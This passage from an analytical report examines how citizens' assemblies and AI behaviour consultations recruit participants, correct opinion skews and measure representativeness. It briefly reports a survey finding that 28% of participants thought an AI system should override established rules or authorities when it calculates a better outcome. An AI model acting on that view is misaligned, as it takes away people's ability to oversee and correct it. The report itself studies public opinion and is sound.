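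The Sortition Foundation (2021), which handled the selection, explained the outcome in a letter that Jersey's parliament published. Fifteen per cent of 45 seats is 6.8, and the selection algorithm picked seven of the nine. Several people then withdrew, including two of the three who had registered as "not very concerned". The foundation said it was nearly impossible to find exact replacements, and organisers had to decide which traits mattered most. For example, they considered it essential to include a 16- or 17-year-old, whatever that person thought about the climate. The final assembly had six people from outside the concerned groups, which the foundation called "quite a success".

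Jersey filled the right number of seats, but with a different mix of people from the UK poll. The foundation had merged "not at all concerned" with "other" and "don't know" because each category was too small to fill separately. If only three registrants were "not very concerned" and two of them withdrew, at least five of the six remaining seats went to people from the merged category. Some of them may have been firm sceptics and others may have had no opinion. In the UK poll, most people outside the concerned groups were "not very concerned".

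The foundation reported "severe skewing towards registrations from those who care more" in every climate assembly. It had used the same merged category for the UK and Scottish assemblies and for many local ones, so merging categories is a common compromise.

A climate jury in the UK had even fewer sceptics to choose from. According to *Details of jury recruitment*, none of the people who responded were "not at all concerned". The organisers tried to recruit extra people who were "not very concerned", but one dropped out before the start. To compensate, they reduced the share of very concerned jurors to 47%, compared with 52% nationally, and included more who were fairly concerned. This kept the jury's average level of concern roughly right, but no juror held the most sceptical view.

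The jury also became unbalanced by party. The organisers had originally matched party support well, but several Conservatives declined to take part once contacted, and Labour supporters ended up with 30% of the seats against a target of 24%. No rural residents replied. Judging by the percentages, the jury had about 30 members, so the Labour surplus was only about two people, but it arose after selection, when the quota could not prevent it.

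Researchers have begun to plan for such withdrawals. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examines how to choose reserves so that a panel stays representative after people drop out. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026) examines how to choose the original members with the same aim. Both approaches are useful when the pool contains spare people of every kind, but in Jersey only two people outside the concerned groups were left after the first selection.

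### Whether the target is reliable

Fabre and colleagues objected that no source for opinions is nearly as reliable as the census. British climate panels partly support this. Climate Assembly UK's target was for 52% of members to be "very concerned" about climate change. About two years later, only 34% of the people selected for a Herefordshire panel were very concerned, although the Sortition Foundation said it had matched that panel to national statistics. Opinion may have changed, or the two polls may have asked different questions. Either way, an organiser who used an out-of-date or badly worded poll could fill nearly a fifth of the seats from the wrong category.

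The split between concerned and unconcerned people seems more stable. About 15% of the public fell outside the concerned groups in the 2019 poll, compared with about 20% of the people selected in Herefordshire. This is a reason to use broad categories, like those the foundation used in Jersey, at least when the aim is to prevent one side from dominating.

A target also doesn't have to be very accurate to improve a panel, as long as it is closer to the truth than the panel would be without it. If Austria's organisers had set a quota for worried people, their poll would have had to be wrong by more than 21 points to make the Klimarat less representative on that measure. Jersey's borrowed target was a guess about a different population, but the size of the pool limited its assembly more than the quality of the poll did. If the true share of unconcerned islanders had been 8% instead of 15%, a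 proportional panel would still have had three or four of them, whereas a random draw from the registrants would have produced one on average. If the true share had been 25%, the assembly would have needed 11 unconcerned people, more than had registered.

The objection is much stronger when the skew is modest. Among those who attended the Danish deliberative poll, the share of euro supporters was 6 percentage points too high. A quota based on an opinion poll with a 6-point error could have doubled that skew or removed it, and the organisers would not have known which.

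### False answers on the registration form

Organisers can ask for proof of age or address, but they cannot check how worried someone is about the climate. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, show how much a false answer can raise a volunteer's chance of selection. In their example, an organiser wants a panel of ten with two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change. The pool has 96 people who are more concerned and four who are less concerned, proportions they took from a real selection. If everyone answers honestly, the 96 more concerned volunteers compete for eight seats, and each has about an 8% chance. If one of them claims to be less concerned, that person joins a group of five competing for two seats and has a 40% chance.

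No selection algorithm can completely remove this incentive to misreport. To correct a skewed pool, an algorithm has to give people with underrepresented views a better chance of selection, and anyone can claim to hold those views. The choice of algorithm does affect how much a person can gain by misreporting. Under algorithms that avoid giving anyone a very high chance of selection, such as Goldilocks, a larger pool reduces that gain, which is a practical reason to send more invitation letters. A larger pool does not reliably reduce it under LEXIMIN.

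The direct evidence on how often people lie is anecdotal. Baharav and Flanigan, citing practitioners, report that people who misreport usually claim to belong to under-represented groups, particularly when the trait is hard to check. They seem to act alone rather than as part of a campaign.

Even rare lying could distort a category that few volunteers truly belong to. If all four of Climate Assembly UK's "not at all concerned" volunteers were honest and four of the other 1,700 or so had falsely claimed the same, half the people in that category would have been lying. Ticking the wrong box by accident would have the same effect. A few false answers would matter far less in a pool with many unconcerned people, such as Herefordshire's.

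A second questionnaire can reveal part of the problem. At registration, 19 of Climate Assembly UK's 108 members said they were not very or not at all concerned about climate change. On the first evening, 11 of the roughly 94 who answered said the same. Some of the missing eight may not have filled in the questionnaire, and others may have become more worried after receiving the invitation. The rest could have exaggerated their indifference to get a seat. Readers cannot separate these explanations using the published totals, but the organisers could have done so by linking each member's two answers.

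### Unusual volunteers and opinions without a quota

Volunteers who truthfully say they are unconcerned about climate change may still differ from other unconcerned people, perhaps by being more interested in politics or more committed to opposing climate policy. As with an education quota, giving unconcerned people their share of the seats corrects the panel's other opinions only if the volunteers think like the unconcerned people who did not volunteer.

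In Jersey, seven of the nine registrants outside the concerned groups got a place, compared with about one in eleven of the others. The lottery therefore did little to choose among the sceptics, and which of them took part depended largely on the few who had chosen to register.

If the unconcerned people who volunteer are atypical, their effect on votes is limited because they hold few seats. Suppose 20% of unconcerned people would support a carbon tax after deliberation, but 50% of the unconcerned volunteers would. If these volunteers hold 15% of the seats, the panel's support for the tax will be 4.5 points too high. The very concerned held half the seats in Climate Assembly UK, so atypical people among them could shift the result much further. Atypical sceptics may affect discussion more than votes if they don't make the arguments that most sceptics find convincing.

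Organisers can also choose the wrong opinion to balance. Herefordshire's quota for concern left the panel short of Conservatives. Members of Luxembourg's panel differed from the public in how they ranked jobs against the environment and in their satisfaction with the government, and a quota for concern would not necessarily have corrected either difference. Past votes can be checked against official results, but American pollsters who weighted by them still underestimated Republican support.

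Adding a quota for every relevant opinion soon becomes impractical, because each quota makes a valid panel harder to find and adds another personal question to the form. Organisers could set quotas for the one or two opinions most relevant to the topic and only measure the others, so that any remaining skew would at least be visible.

A quota for opinions also cannot correct a one-sided question. Jersey's assembly had to answer "How should Jersey work together to become carbon neutral?", according to Involve. Someone who thought the island should not try would have had little to contribute, even with a guaranteed seat. Mike Jackson chaired the parliamentary panel that scrutinised the process. In the States Assembly's report on it, he expected conclusions "somewhat skewed to the aspirations of the Government". Filling all 6.8 seats would not have solved the problem he described.

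### Changing who accepts the invitation

A better mix of volunteers would reduce the need for all these corrections. Recruitment efforts improve the mix only if they raise acceptance rates proportionally more among reluctant people. Suppose 5% of worried people and 1% of unworried people accept a standard invitation. A better letter that raises both rates by a fifth would bring in more people but leave the ratio at five to one. An incentive that persuaded a further 2% of each group would raise the rates to 7% and 3% and cut the ratio to just over two to one.

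In *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues tested the wording of invitations in an experiment in Austria. In August 2023, the national statistics office wrote to 14,999 randomly selected people about one-day assemblies on the lessons of the COVID-19 pandemic, one in each of the country's nine states. The standard letter asked for people's ideas and solutions. A second version stressed their experiences, and a third stressed that views differ and that people who are seldom heard should have a voice.

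The "voice" letter brought in about 17% more volunteers than the standard one. The researchers also measured locus of control, the extent to which people believe they can influence what happens to them. On a five-point scale, people who attended the assemblies averaged 3.95, compared with 3.50 in a survey of the public. Those who came in response to the "voice" letter scored about 0.13 lower than those who received the standard one. That closed roughly a quarter of the gap at almost no cost, but this group still differed clearly from the public.

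It is less clear whether the letter attracted people with less education. Bechtold and colleagues had expected it to appeal especially to people without a high-school diploma, but report that it mainly attracted people who had one. However, their model for this comparison has no separate term for education, so its estimate mixes the letter's effect with the greater tendency of people with a diploma to accept any invitation.

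The study does not report whether the letters changed the balance of opinion on pandemic policy. The wording may still affect who responds in ways related to the topic, because people who answered the "experience" letter reported more harm to their physical and mental health from the pandemic than those who answered the standard one. This could bring in useful perspectives or create a new skew. Organisers testing a letter should compare respondents' opinions as well as their numbers.

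The case for higher payment is stronger. Someone who cares about the climate has a reason to attend without being paid, so money should make more difference to someone who doesn't. The panels above already paid their members. Climate Assembly UK gave £150 per weekend plus expenses. Jersey's Climate Conversation, the wider consultation that included the assembly, offered £420 for 14 sessions of two and a half hours, or about £12 an hour. Both pools were still severely short of unconcerned people, so payments of this size are not enough on their own.

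Larger payments might work better, but there is little evidence on how they affect the mix of opinions. Bechtold and colleagues cite earlier American research by Neblo's team, which found that incentives such as substantial payments or contact with members of Congress raised participation by around 14%. They warn that such incentives are hard to use on a large scale and might attract a different selection of people. Money could correct a shortage of unconcerned people but create a surplus of people with low incomes or free weekends. Demographic quotas could correct some of that surplus, which would be easier than finding sceptics who never registered.

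Sending more letters can help organisers fill an attitude quota even if the mix of volunteers stays the same. Jersey's 9,000 letters produced nine people outside the concerned groups, so another 9,000 might have produced about nine more. The organisers could then have chosen from this larger group by a real lottery and replaced anyone who withdrew with someone of similar views. The volunteers would have been just as self-selected, but the panel's balance would have depended less on any one of them.

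The invitations to Climate Assembly UK and Jersey's assembly both named the topic. Organisers could also invite people to discuss one of several possible issues and announce which one after registration, which should attract fewer enthusiasts for any one of them. Some people would reasonably refuse to commit several weekends without knowing the subject, and others would withdraw once they learned it. But organisers would have the registration answers of those who withdrew, so they could see how much the topic had changed the pool.

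## How panels on AI behaviour have been recruited

Since 2023, several AI developers have consulted members of the public online about how chatbots should behave. Those that name a supplier used a commercial survey company. Three of these exercises have detailed public accounts.

The developer Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the results became training instructions. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a weekend deliberative poll on chatbots in four countries, described in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). In OpenAI's project, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), people ranked chatbot answers,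 and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Of the three groups, only Meta's participants discussed the questions with each other.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 | 1,545 | About 1,000 |
| Countries | US | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 19 |
| Supplier | PureSpectrum | YouGov | Not named |
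| Traits balanced | Age, gender, income, geography | Age, gender, education (also race and region in the US) | No quotas or weights described |
| Screen for familiarity with AI | Yes | None described | None described |
| Prior attitudes compared with the public's | None described | Only with other people who were interested in taking part | None described |

"None described" means that the balance of opinion is unknown. It is not evidence that participants leaned for or against AI.

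### What the survey companies could balance

An organiser who recruits through a survey company depends on the traits the company records. Huang and colleagues could not balance participants by race because PureSpectrum's demographic tools did not allow it. They also left demographics out of their analysis, partly to protect privacy, so their results do not show whether, for example, older participants wanted different principles from younger ones. They avoid claiming that the principles represent the will of the American public.

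Chang and colleagues claim much more, calling Meta's participants "highly representative" of the four countries and the results "generalizable to the general population". They base this on YouGov's weighting of participants to match each country's population on a few demographic traits. But YouGov's panels consist of people who have signed up to take surveys, and in Pew's test of similar online samples, demographic weighting removed only about a tenth of the average error.

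YouGov first interviewed 16,344 people and asked whether they were interested in "a series of online deliberative discussions". A third of them (5,476) were. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group. Of those invited, 1,545 took part. If the organisers had invited everyone interested and the same share had taken part, about 13% of those interviewed would have attended. Turnout was similarly low at the Idaho energy forum and Tomorrow's Europe, where attenders leaned by 10 to 13 points on some questions. Chatbots as a topic may attract a less one-sided group, but a lean of that size is possible when turnout is this low.

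Chang and colleagues do not say whether YouGov mentioned AI when it asked people if they were interested in the discussions. If it didn't, feelings about AI should have had less influence on who said yes, although people may have guessed the topic from the rest of the interview.

Researchers can balance more traits than these. For a survey on AI policy, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) also drew on online opt-in panels, but weighted the answers by nine traits, including party affiliation, home ownership and marital status. This weighting corrects for a shortage of Republicans or Democrats, but it corrects for a shortage of people who distrust AI only to the extent that distrust correlates with the nine traits.

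### Familiarity with AI

The samples differ from the public most clearly in their familiarity with AI. To join the Anthropic exercise, people had to say that they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read a news article about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues received more spam in pilots without this screen.

They assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, because a Pew survey in March 2023 had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But someone can have heard of a product without having read or talked about it recently, so the share who could pass was probably well below 58%, even if awareness had grown by the time of the exercise.

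If the screen excluded 60% of adults, and those adults were 15 percentage points more likely than the rest to want chatbots to refuse medical questions, the sample would understate public support for refusal by 9 points (60% of 15).

An attention check unrelated to AI might have removed careless participants without excluding people who ignore AI news. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend spending more time on education before asking communities with little experience of AI for their views.

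Meta's forum had no such screen, but 59.5% of its American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. The Pew survey seven months earlier found that few Americans had tried ChatGPT. Use was growing quickly, and the forum's figure included other chatbots, but this probably does not explain the whole gap. Among the American participants, chatbot users were about 20 points more favourable than non-users to humanlike chatbots. If users were overrepresented by 30 points, that alone would have raised support by about 6 points.

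Whether this counts as a skew depends on whom the participants are supposed to represent. In its overview, Meta describes the forums both as a way to learn from people who use its products and as representative samples of each country. A sample with many chatbot users may suit the first aim, particularly for questions about how a chatbot should remember conversations or tell jokes. It is less suitable for deciding whether people may use a chatbot to write messages without telling the recipients, who may not use chatbots themselves.

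OpenAI required participants to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries including Mexico, Japan, Chile and Kenya. In many of these countries, people who read English well enough to compare chatbot answers are likely to be better educated than average. OpenAI acknowledges that this requirement and its other criteria introduced selection bias. It also reports that participants varied in how much they used AI, but that does not mean light users and non-users were represented in proportion to their numbers.

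### The published comparison of attitudes

Of the three exercises, only Meta's had a published check on participants' prior opinions. Chang and colleagues compared participants' first answers with the control group's. Both groups rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

The two groups differed significantly on three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. With 36 proposals, chance alone would produce about two significant differences per country, so these results are what one would expect if the groups held the same opinions. However, they do not rule out modest gaps. American participants rated several proposals about half a point lower than the control group did, a difference too small to be statistically significant with samples of this size.

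Germany was different. There, the groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals, including these five:

| Proposal (shortened) | Control group | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if users are not told | 3.53 | 2.76 |
| Let informed users use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 4.83 | 3.77 |
| Use people's online activity to personalise answers | 4.98 | 4.04 |
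| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | 7.59 | 8.23 |
| Rely mainly on globally recognised authorities, such as the World Health Organization | 7.14 | 7.71 |

Participants were more cautious than the control group about intimacy and personal data, and more favourable to scientific and international sources. Chang and colleagues consider the differences small and point out that both groups were on the same side of the midpoint. This is fair for most of the differences, but participants opposed using people's online activity while the control group was almost exactly neutral, so an organiser relying on the participants alone would have seen opposition that the control group did not share.

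The German gap probably reflects who was willing to give up a weekend. People in the control group only had to fill in another questionnaire, and 81% of them did, whereas 40% of those invited to the discussions attended.

The larger limitation, in all four countries, is that everyone in the control group had expressed interest in taking part, so the comparison cannot detect any difference between interested and uninterested people. America in One Room avoided this problem by including in its control group people who would have refused to take part. YouGov had already interviewed the 10,868 people who were not interested in Meta's panel. If those interviews included the chatbot questions, Meta's organisers could still run nearly the same test, without recruiting anyone else, by comparing the answers of all 16,344 people interviewed with those of the 1,545 who took part. Only the difference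 between YouGov's panel and the public would remain unmeasured.

Stanford has kept using control groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) covers an October 2024 forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, with 1,033 in the control group. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the United States (273 in the control group) and 52 from Colorado (67 in the control group). With only 52 participants, the Colorado group's result on an evenly split question would have a standard error of about 7 points.

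A month later, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI wearables, such as smart glasses, in the United States and India. Meta reports a sample of 550 people. The report from Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), published in June, again compares participants with a control group.

In November 2025, six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and the AI developer Cohere, joined Stanford in a forum on AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the 503 participants from the United States and India as a representative sample, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* calls the samples "nationally representative". Neither page lists the traits on which these descriptions are based, though Meta's refers readers to a full report. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. Stanford planned another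 forum with more companies for 2026.

### What organisers did with the answers

The way an organiser combines people's answers can make a skew in the sample more or less important. Anthropic's exercise used Polis, an online tool that groups participants by how they vote. Huang and colleagues scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

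Each statement's score is the product of the estimated chances that a random member of each opinion group agrees with it. The votes produced two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.

Because the formula ignores the size of each group, it gives some protection against self-selection. Suppose the public consists of two equal groups, and 95% of one and 40% of the other agree with a statement, so public support is 67.5%. If the first group fills 80% of the places, support in the sample rises to 84%, but the consensus score stays at 0.38 and the statement still fails. If nobody from the second group takes part, the score rises to 0.95 and the statement passes. The method protects an under-represented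 minority, but not one that the familiarity screen excluded. A very small minority may also be too small for Polis to identify as a separate group.

Anthropic trained one test model on the resulting principles and another, in the same way, on its own. The two performed about equally well on language and maths, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore notes that a small internal team again wrote Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published that January, with advice from outside experts and the model itself. Any skew in the 2023 sample has therefore had little direct effect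 on the company's products.

OpenAI changed its rules as a result of its 2025 exercise. It had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In the 2025 exercise, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

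The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People's politics and religion probably affect their views on these subjects more than their views on whether a chatbot should admit uncertainty. A different mix of participants could therefore have changed the proposals, even if overall agreement had stayed near 80%. OpenAI's staff can limit the damage from a skewed sample by rejecting bad proposals, but they cannot approve a proposal that no participant's answers suggested. OpenAI has published the data, so other researchers can look for groups with different preferences.

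Meta says in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that its 2023 forum was meant to complement input from experts and other stakeholders. Its overview gives an automatic muting tool for virtual worlds as an example of a product change, but that tool came from an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse, not from the forums on AI.

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, an international series of consultations on AI, have had a wider audience. The project's *Democracy and AI* lists Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among the organisations that used the findings. The project developed one round, on AI agents, alongside the industry-wide forum, according to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

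In the Global Dialogues, 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28% thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. The project reports these as shares of participants, and without a benchmark, readers should not treat them as shares of the public. If participants were 10 points more favourable to AI than the public, the 58% majority would fall to a 48% minority among the public, while the 28% would be a minority either way. Organisers could check for such a lean by including questions from an established international survey in each round.

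### Proposals for assemblies on AI

Conventional citizens' assemblies on AI have been less common. The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence brought together 40 residents of 21 states by videoconference for eight days. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, a Tech Policy Press article by the research team that ran the assembly, describes the participants as a diverse group randomly selected from the US adult population.

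In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for using random selection to govern AI. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, still prefers in-person assemblies in many countries, leading to a global one. But in an August 2026 essay, she worries that there may not be time, and proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, which could produce draft principles within months. People around the world would then deliberate online, after which local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

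The first stage would reach only people who use the chatbots. Landemore accepts that a "possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity" would give the draft limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. Landemore cites Anthropic's AI-led interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries as evidence that large consultations are feasible. Interviewing more Claude users would not bring in people who avoid AI.

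The later stages could correct this if they recruited non-users, but Landemore does not say how organisers should select people for the online deliberation or the assemblies, or whether they should balance attitudes to AI. Later participants would also start from a draft that non-users had no part in writing. They could amend it, but might never think of a principle it left out.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published on 23 September, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, give a global assembly a more specific role. AI companies and governments might all prefer to slow down together, but each fears that the others will carry on. The essay argues that they need independent verification and a witness that all sides find credible. The proposed assembly would be "representative of humanity's diversity" and independent of both the leading AI companies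 and national governments.

Opinion balance is especially important for this role. If people who feared AI were much more likely to accept the invitation, a government that wanted faster development could dismiss the assembly's verdict, even if its members were diverse in nationality, age and income. Diversity and proportionality also conflict on a panel this small relative to the population. With 100 seats, each member would represent about 80 million people, and many countries would have no member. Organisers could not balance attitudes within most countries. They could set attitude quotas for the whole assembly, but would need a survey that measured attitudes to AI in the same way across the world.

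Other organisations support assemblies but have not yet specified who should sit on them. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* recommends selection by lottery, partly so that responsibility for decisions rotates, and calls for equal attention to representativeness and the quality of discussion. The Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition, wants both community assemblies and global deliberation to feed into international negotiations. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

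The campaign's home page, Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, says that everyone affected by community decisions about AI should inform them, but does not specify how to select members. In September 2026, the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The toolkit could easily include a few standard questions about AI for volunteers to answer when they register. As with local climate assemblies, organisers could then pool the answers from many panels and compare them with a benchmark survey.

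## How well demographic traits predict views on AI

The AI consultations that balanced their participants mostly did so by traits such as age, gender and income. American surveys, and studies of how people judge chatbot answers, suggest that these traits predict views on AI only weakly, although some groups do differ.

### Concern, trust and regulation

Americans have grown more negative about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 9% were more excited than concerned. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. In the same report, 27% had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly.

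Two other surveys from 2026 show how opinions differ between groups. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults about AI's effect on the United States over ten years and about regulation. The party figures on concern come from an earlier survey by Pew Research Center (2025).

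| Opinion | Women / men | Under 30 / 65 and over | Democrats / Republicans | Non-users / heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | – | 55% / 59% | 51% / 50% | – |
| AI will be bad for society (Gottfried and colleagues) | 43% / 36% | 48% / 35% | 43% / 37% | – |
| AI will be bad for the US (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | – | 47% / 30% | 41% / 36% | 54% / 29% |
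| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | – | 74% / 70% | 80% / 58% | 71% / 63% |

The largest gap in the table is 25 points, between non-users, who had not used AI in the past month, and heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. But the survey had only about 250 non-users, and when Annenberg asked the same question in February and March, the gap was 12 points. Both gaps are uncertain by roughly 10 points either way. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults was 21 points in the earlier survey and 17 in the later one, so it isn't clear that use matters more than age. Both seem to matter more than sex or party for expectations about AI's effects.

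Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were more pessimistic about AI than those aged 65 and over, even though more of them used chatbots (66% compared with 23%). An organiser who recruits more young people to correct a shortage may therefore also end up with more chatbot users.

The effect of an education quota is harder to estimate because Gottfried and colleagues break down their results by family income, not education. In the upper-income group, 33% expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 42% in the middle-income group and 40% in the lower.

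Even the direction of an age gap can depend on the question. YouGov (2026) found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust AI, but Gallup found that adults under 30 were less likely than the public as a whole to trust businesses' use of it (20% against 27%). Age gaps can also narrow quickly. In 2024, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 20 percentage points higher among adults aged 65 and over than among those under 30. By June 2026, the difference was 4 points.

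Party hardly predicts concern about AI, but it predicts some views on policy. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* describes support for more regulation as bipartisan. This is compatible with Annenberg's 22-point gap because most people in both parties think the government has done too little. The parties are further apart on AI diplomacy. In Gallup's research with SCSP, an American think tank, 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted the US to develop AI with a large group of allies.

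These party differences can reverse. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt this way. The change of president probably explains the reversal. A panel with too few Republicans would have been more confident in government regulation than the public was in 2024, and less confident in 2026.

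### How much of the variation a trait explains

A gap between two groups' averages says little about how well group membership predicts one person's view. Researchers measure the latter with variance explained, or $R^2$, the share of the variation in people's answers that lies between groups instead of within them. Suppose a share $w_g$ of the public belongs to group $g$, a share $p_g$ of that group holds some opinion, and a share $p$ of the whole public holds it. Then

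$$R^2=\frac{\sum_g w_g\,(p_g-p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

$R^2$ is 0 if every group has the same mix of opinions, and 1 if everyone within each group agrees but the groups differ. For two groups of equal size and an evenly split public, $R^2$ is the square of the gap between the groups, so group membership explains 4% of the variation when the gap is 20 points and 25% when it is 50 points.

If Democrats and Republicans each make up half the public, the 22-point gap between them on regulation explains about 6% of the variation in views on it. The best guess for a member of either party is "too little regulation," so learning a stranger's party would not change the guess. Annenberg's three levels of AI use explain about 3% of the variation in whether people expect AI to be bad for the country, and the 5-point party gap on that question explains about 0.25%.

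Organisers can use $R^2$ to estimate how much a quota will help. When people with a certain opinion are slightly more likely to volunteer, the resulting skew is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, the total variation. A quota fixes the size of each group, leaving only the skew within groups, which is proportional to the average of $p_g(1-p_g)$, the variation within groups. The quota therefore removes a fraction of the skew equal to $R^2$. On regulation, a party quota would remove about 6% of this kind of skew.

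A person's own earlier answer is a far better predictor. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, and their two answers on AI's effect on the US had a correlation of 0.64, which gives an $R^2$ of 41%. This figure is only roughly comparable with those for party and use, because it uses the whole answer scale and leaves out people who were unsure. Even so, an organiser would probably learn more about a volunteer's views from one question about AI on a registration form than from all the usual census traits.

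### Judgements about AI answers

Consultations on AI behaviour often ask people to judge specific chatbot answers, and demographics might predict those judgements better than they predict general attitudes. Much of the research on this question uses two datasets, DICES and PRISM.

For one part of the *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers from each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. Each participant judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unacceptable reply. The researchers later removed 19 participants for careless work.

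*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a user mentions a "lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. The exchange was called unsafe by 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters. The groups had only 23 and 25 members, and the researchers chose the example to illustrate disagreement, so most gaps are probably smaller. Across a larger set of conversations, ethnicity alone had no clear relationship with the ratings, but ethnicity and gender together did. East Asian women, for instance, were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe.

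Their statistical models have an $R^2$ of up to 30% before counting differences between individual raters and conversations. This doesn't contradict the low figures above, because the models include the phase of data collection as well as demographics, so the 30% can't be attributed to demographics alone. Phase was linked to the largest differences in ratings, and the phases used different raters and, in one case, different conversations.

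For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. Participants chose what to discuss, so a group might have preferred a model only because it was good at that group's favourite topics. The researchers therefore compared people who had asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, and found that their preferences still differed.

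Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a sample of participants choose one model for everybody. In the American data, 100 randomly drawn men tended to choose models that suited the public less well than those chosen by 100 people from the full sample. A sample of 100 White people did slightly better for the public as a whole, but worse for everyone who was not White. Many people would have preferred a different model no matter who chose, since even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of beating three randomly chosen rivals in a participant's ratings.

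Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) later tested prediction directly in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They trained a language model to predict people's ratings, varied the information it received about each person, and tested it on people it had not seen. Adding all the available demographics generally improved the predictions only slightly, including on DICES. The exception was a set of American opinion-poll questions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. Examples of a person's earlier ratings helped significantly in all four of the larger datasets. The PRISM results were too noisy to show much because the dataset supplied only about 8,000 ratings.

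In Li, Mire and colleagues' *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to receive each of 150 requests. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27%.

The 2.3% is low partly because the requests ranged from harmless to extremely dangerous, and no trait of the rater can explain why nearly everyone rates one request as worse than another. If a quarter of the variation came from differences between people, 2.3% of the total would be about 9% of that quarter. *PluriHarms* found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower harm ratings on average. But its test treated each person's 150 ratings as largely separate evidence, and there were only 100 people, so those differences are less certain than they look.

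*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexism labels on tweets, shows the same pattern more strongly. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else about the raters.

### Where demographic differences matter

A difference too small to predict anyone's view can still mislead an organiser who averages thousands of ratings, because averaging removes chance variation but not bias.

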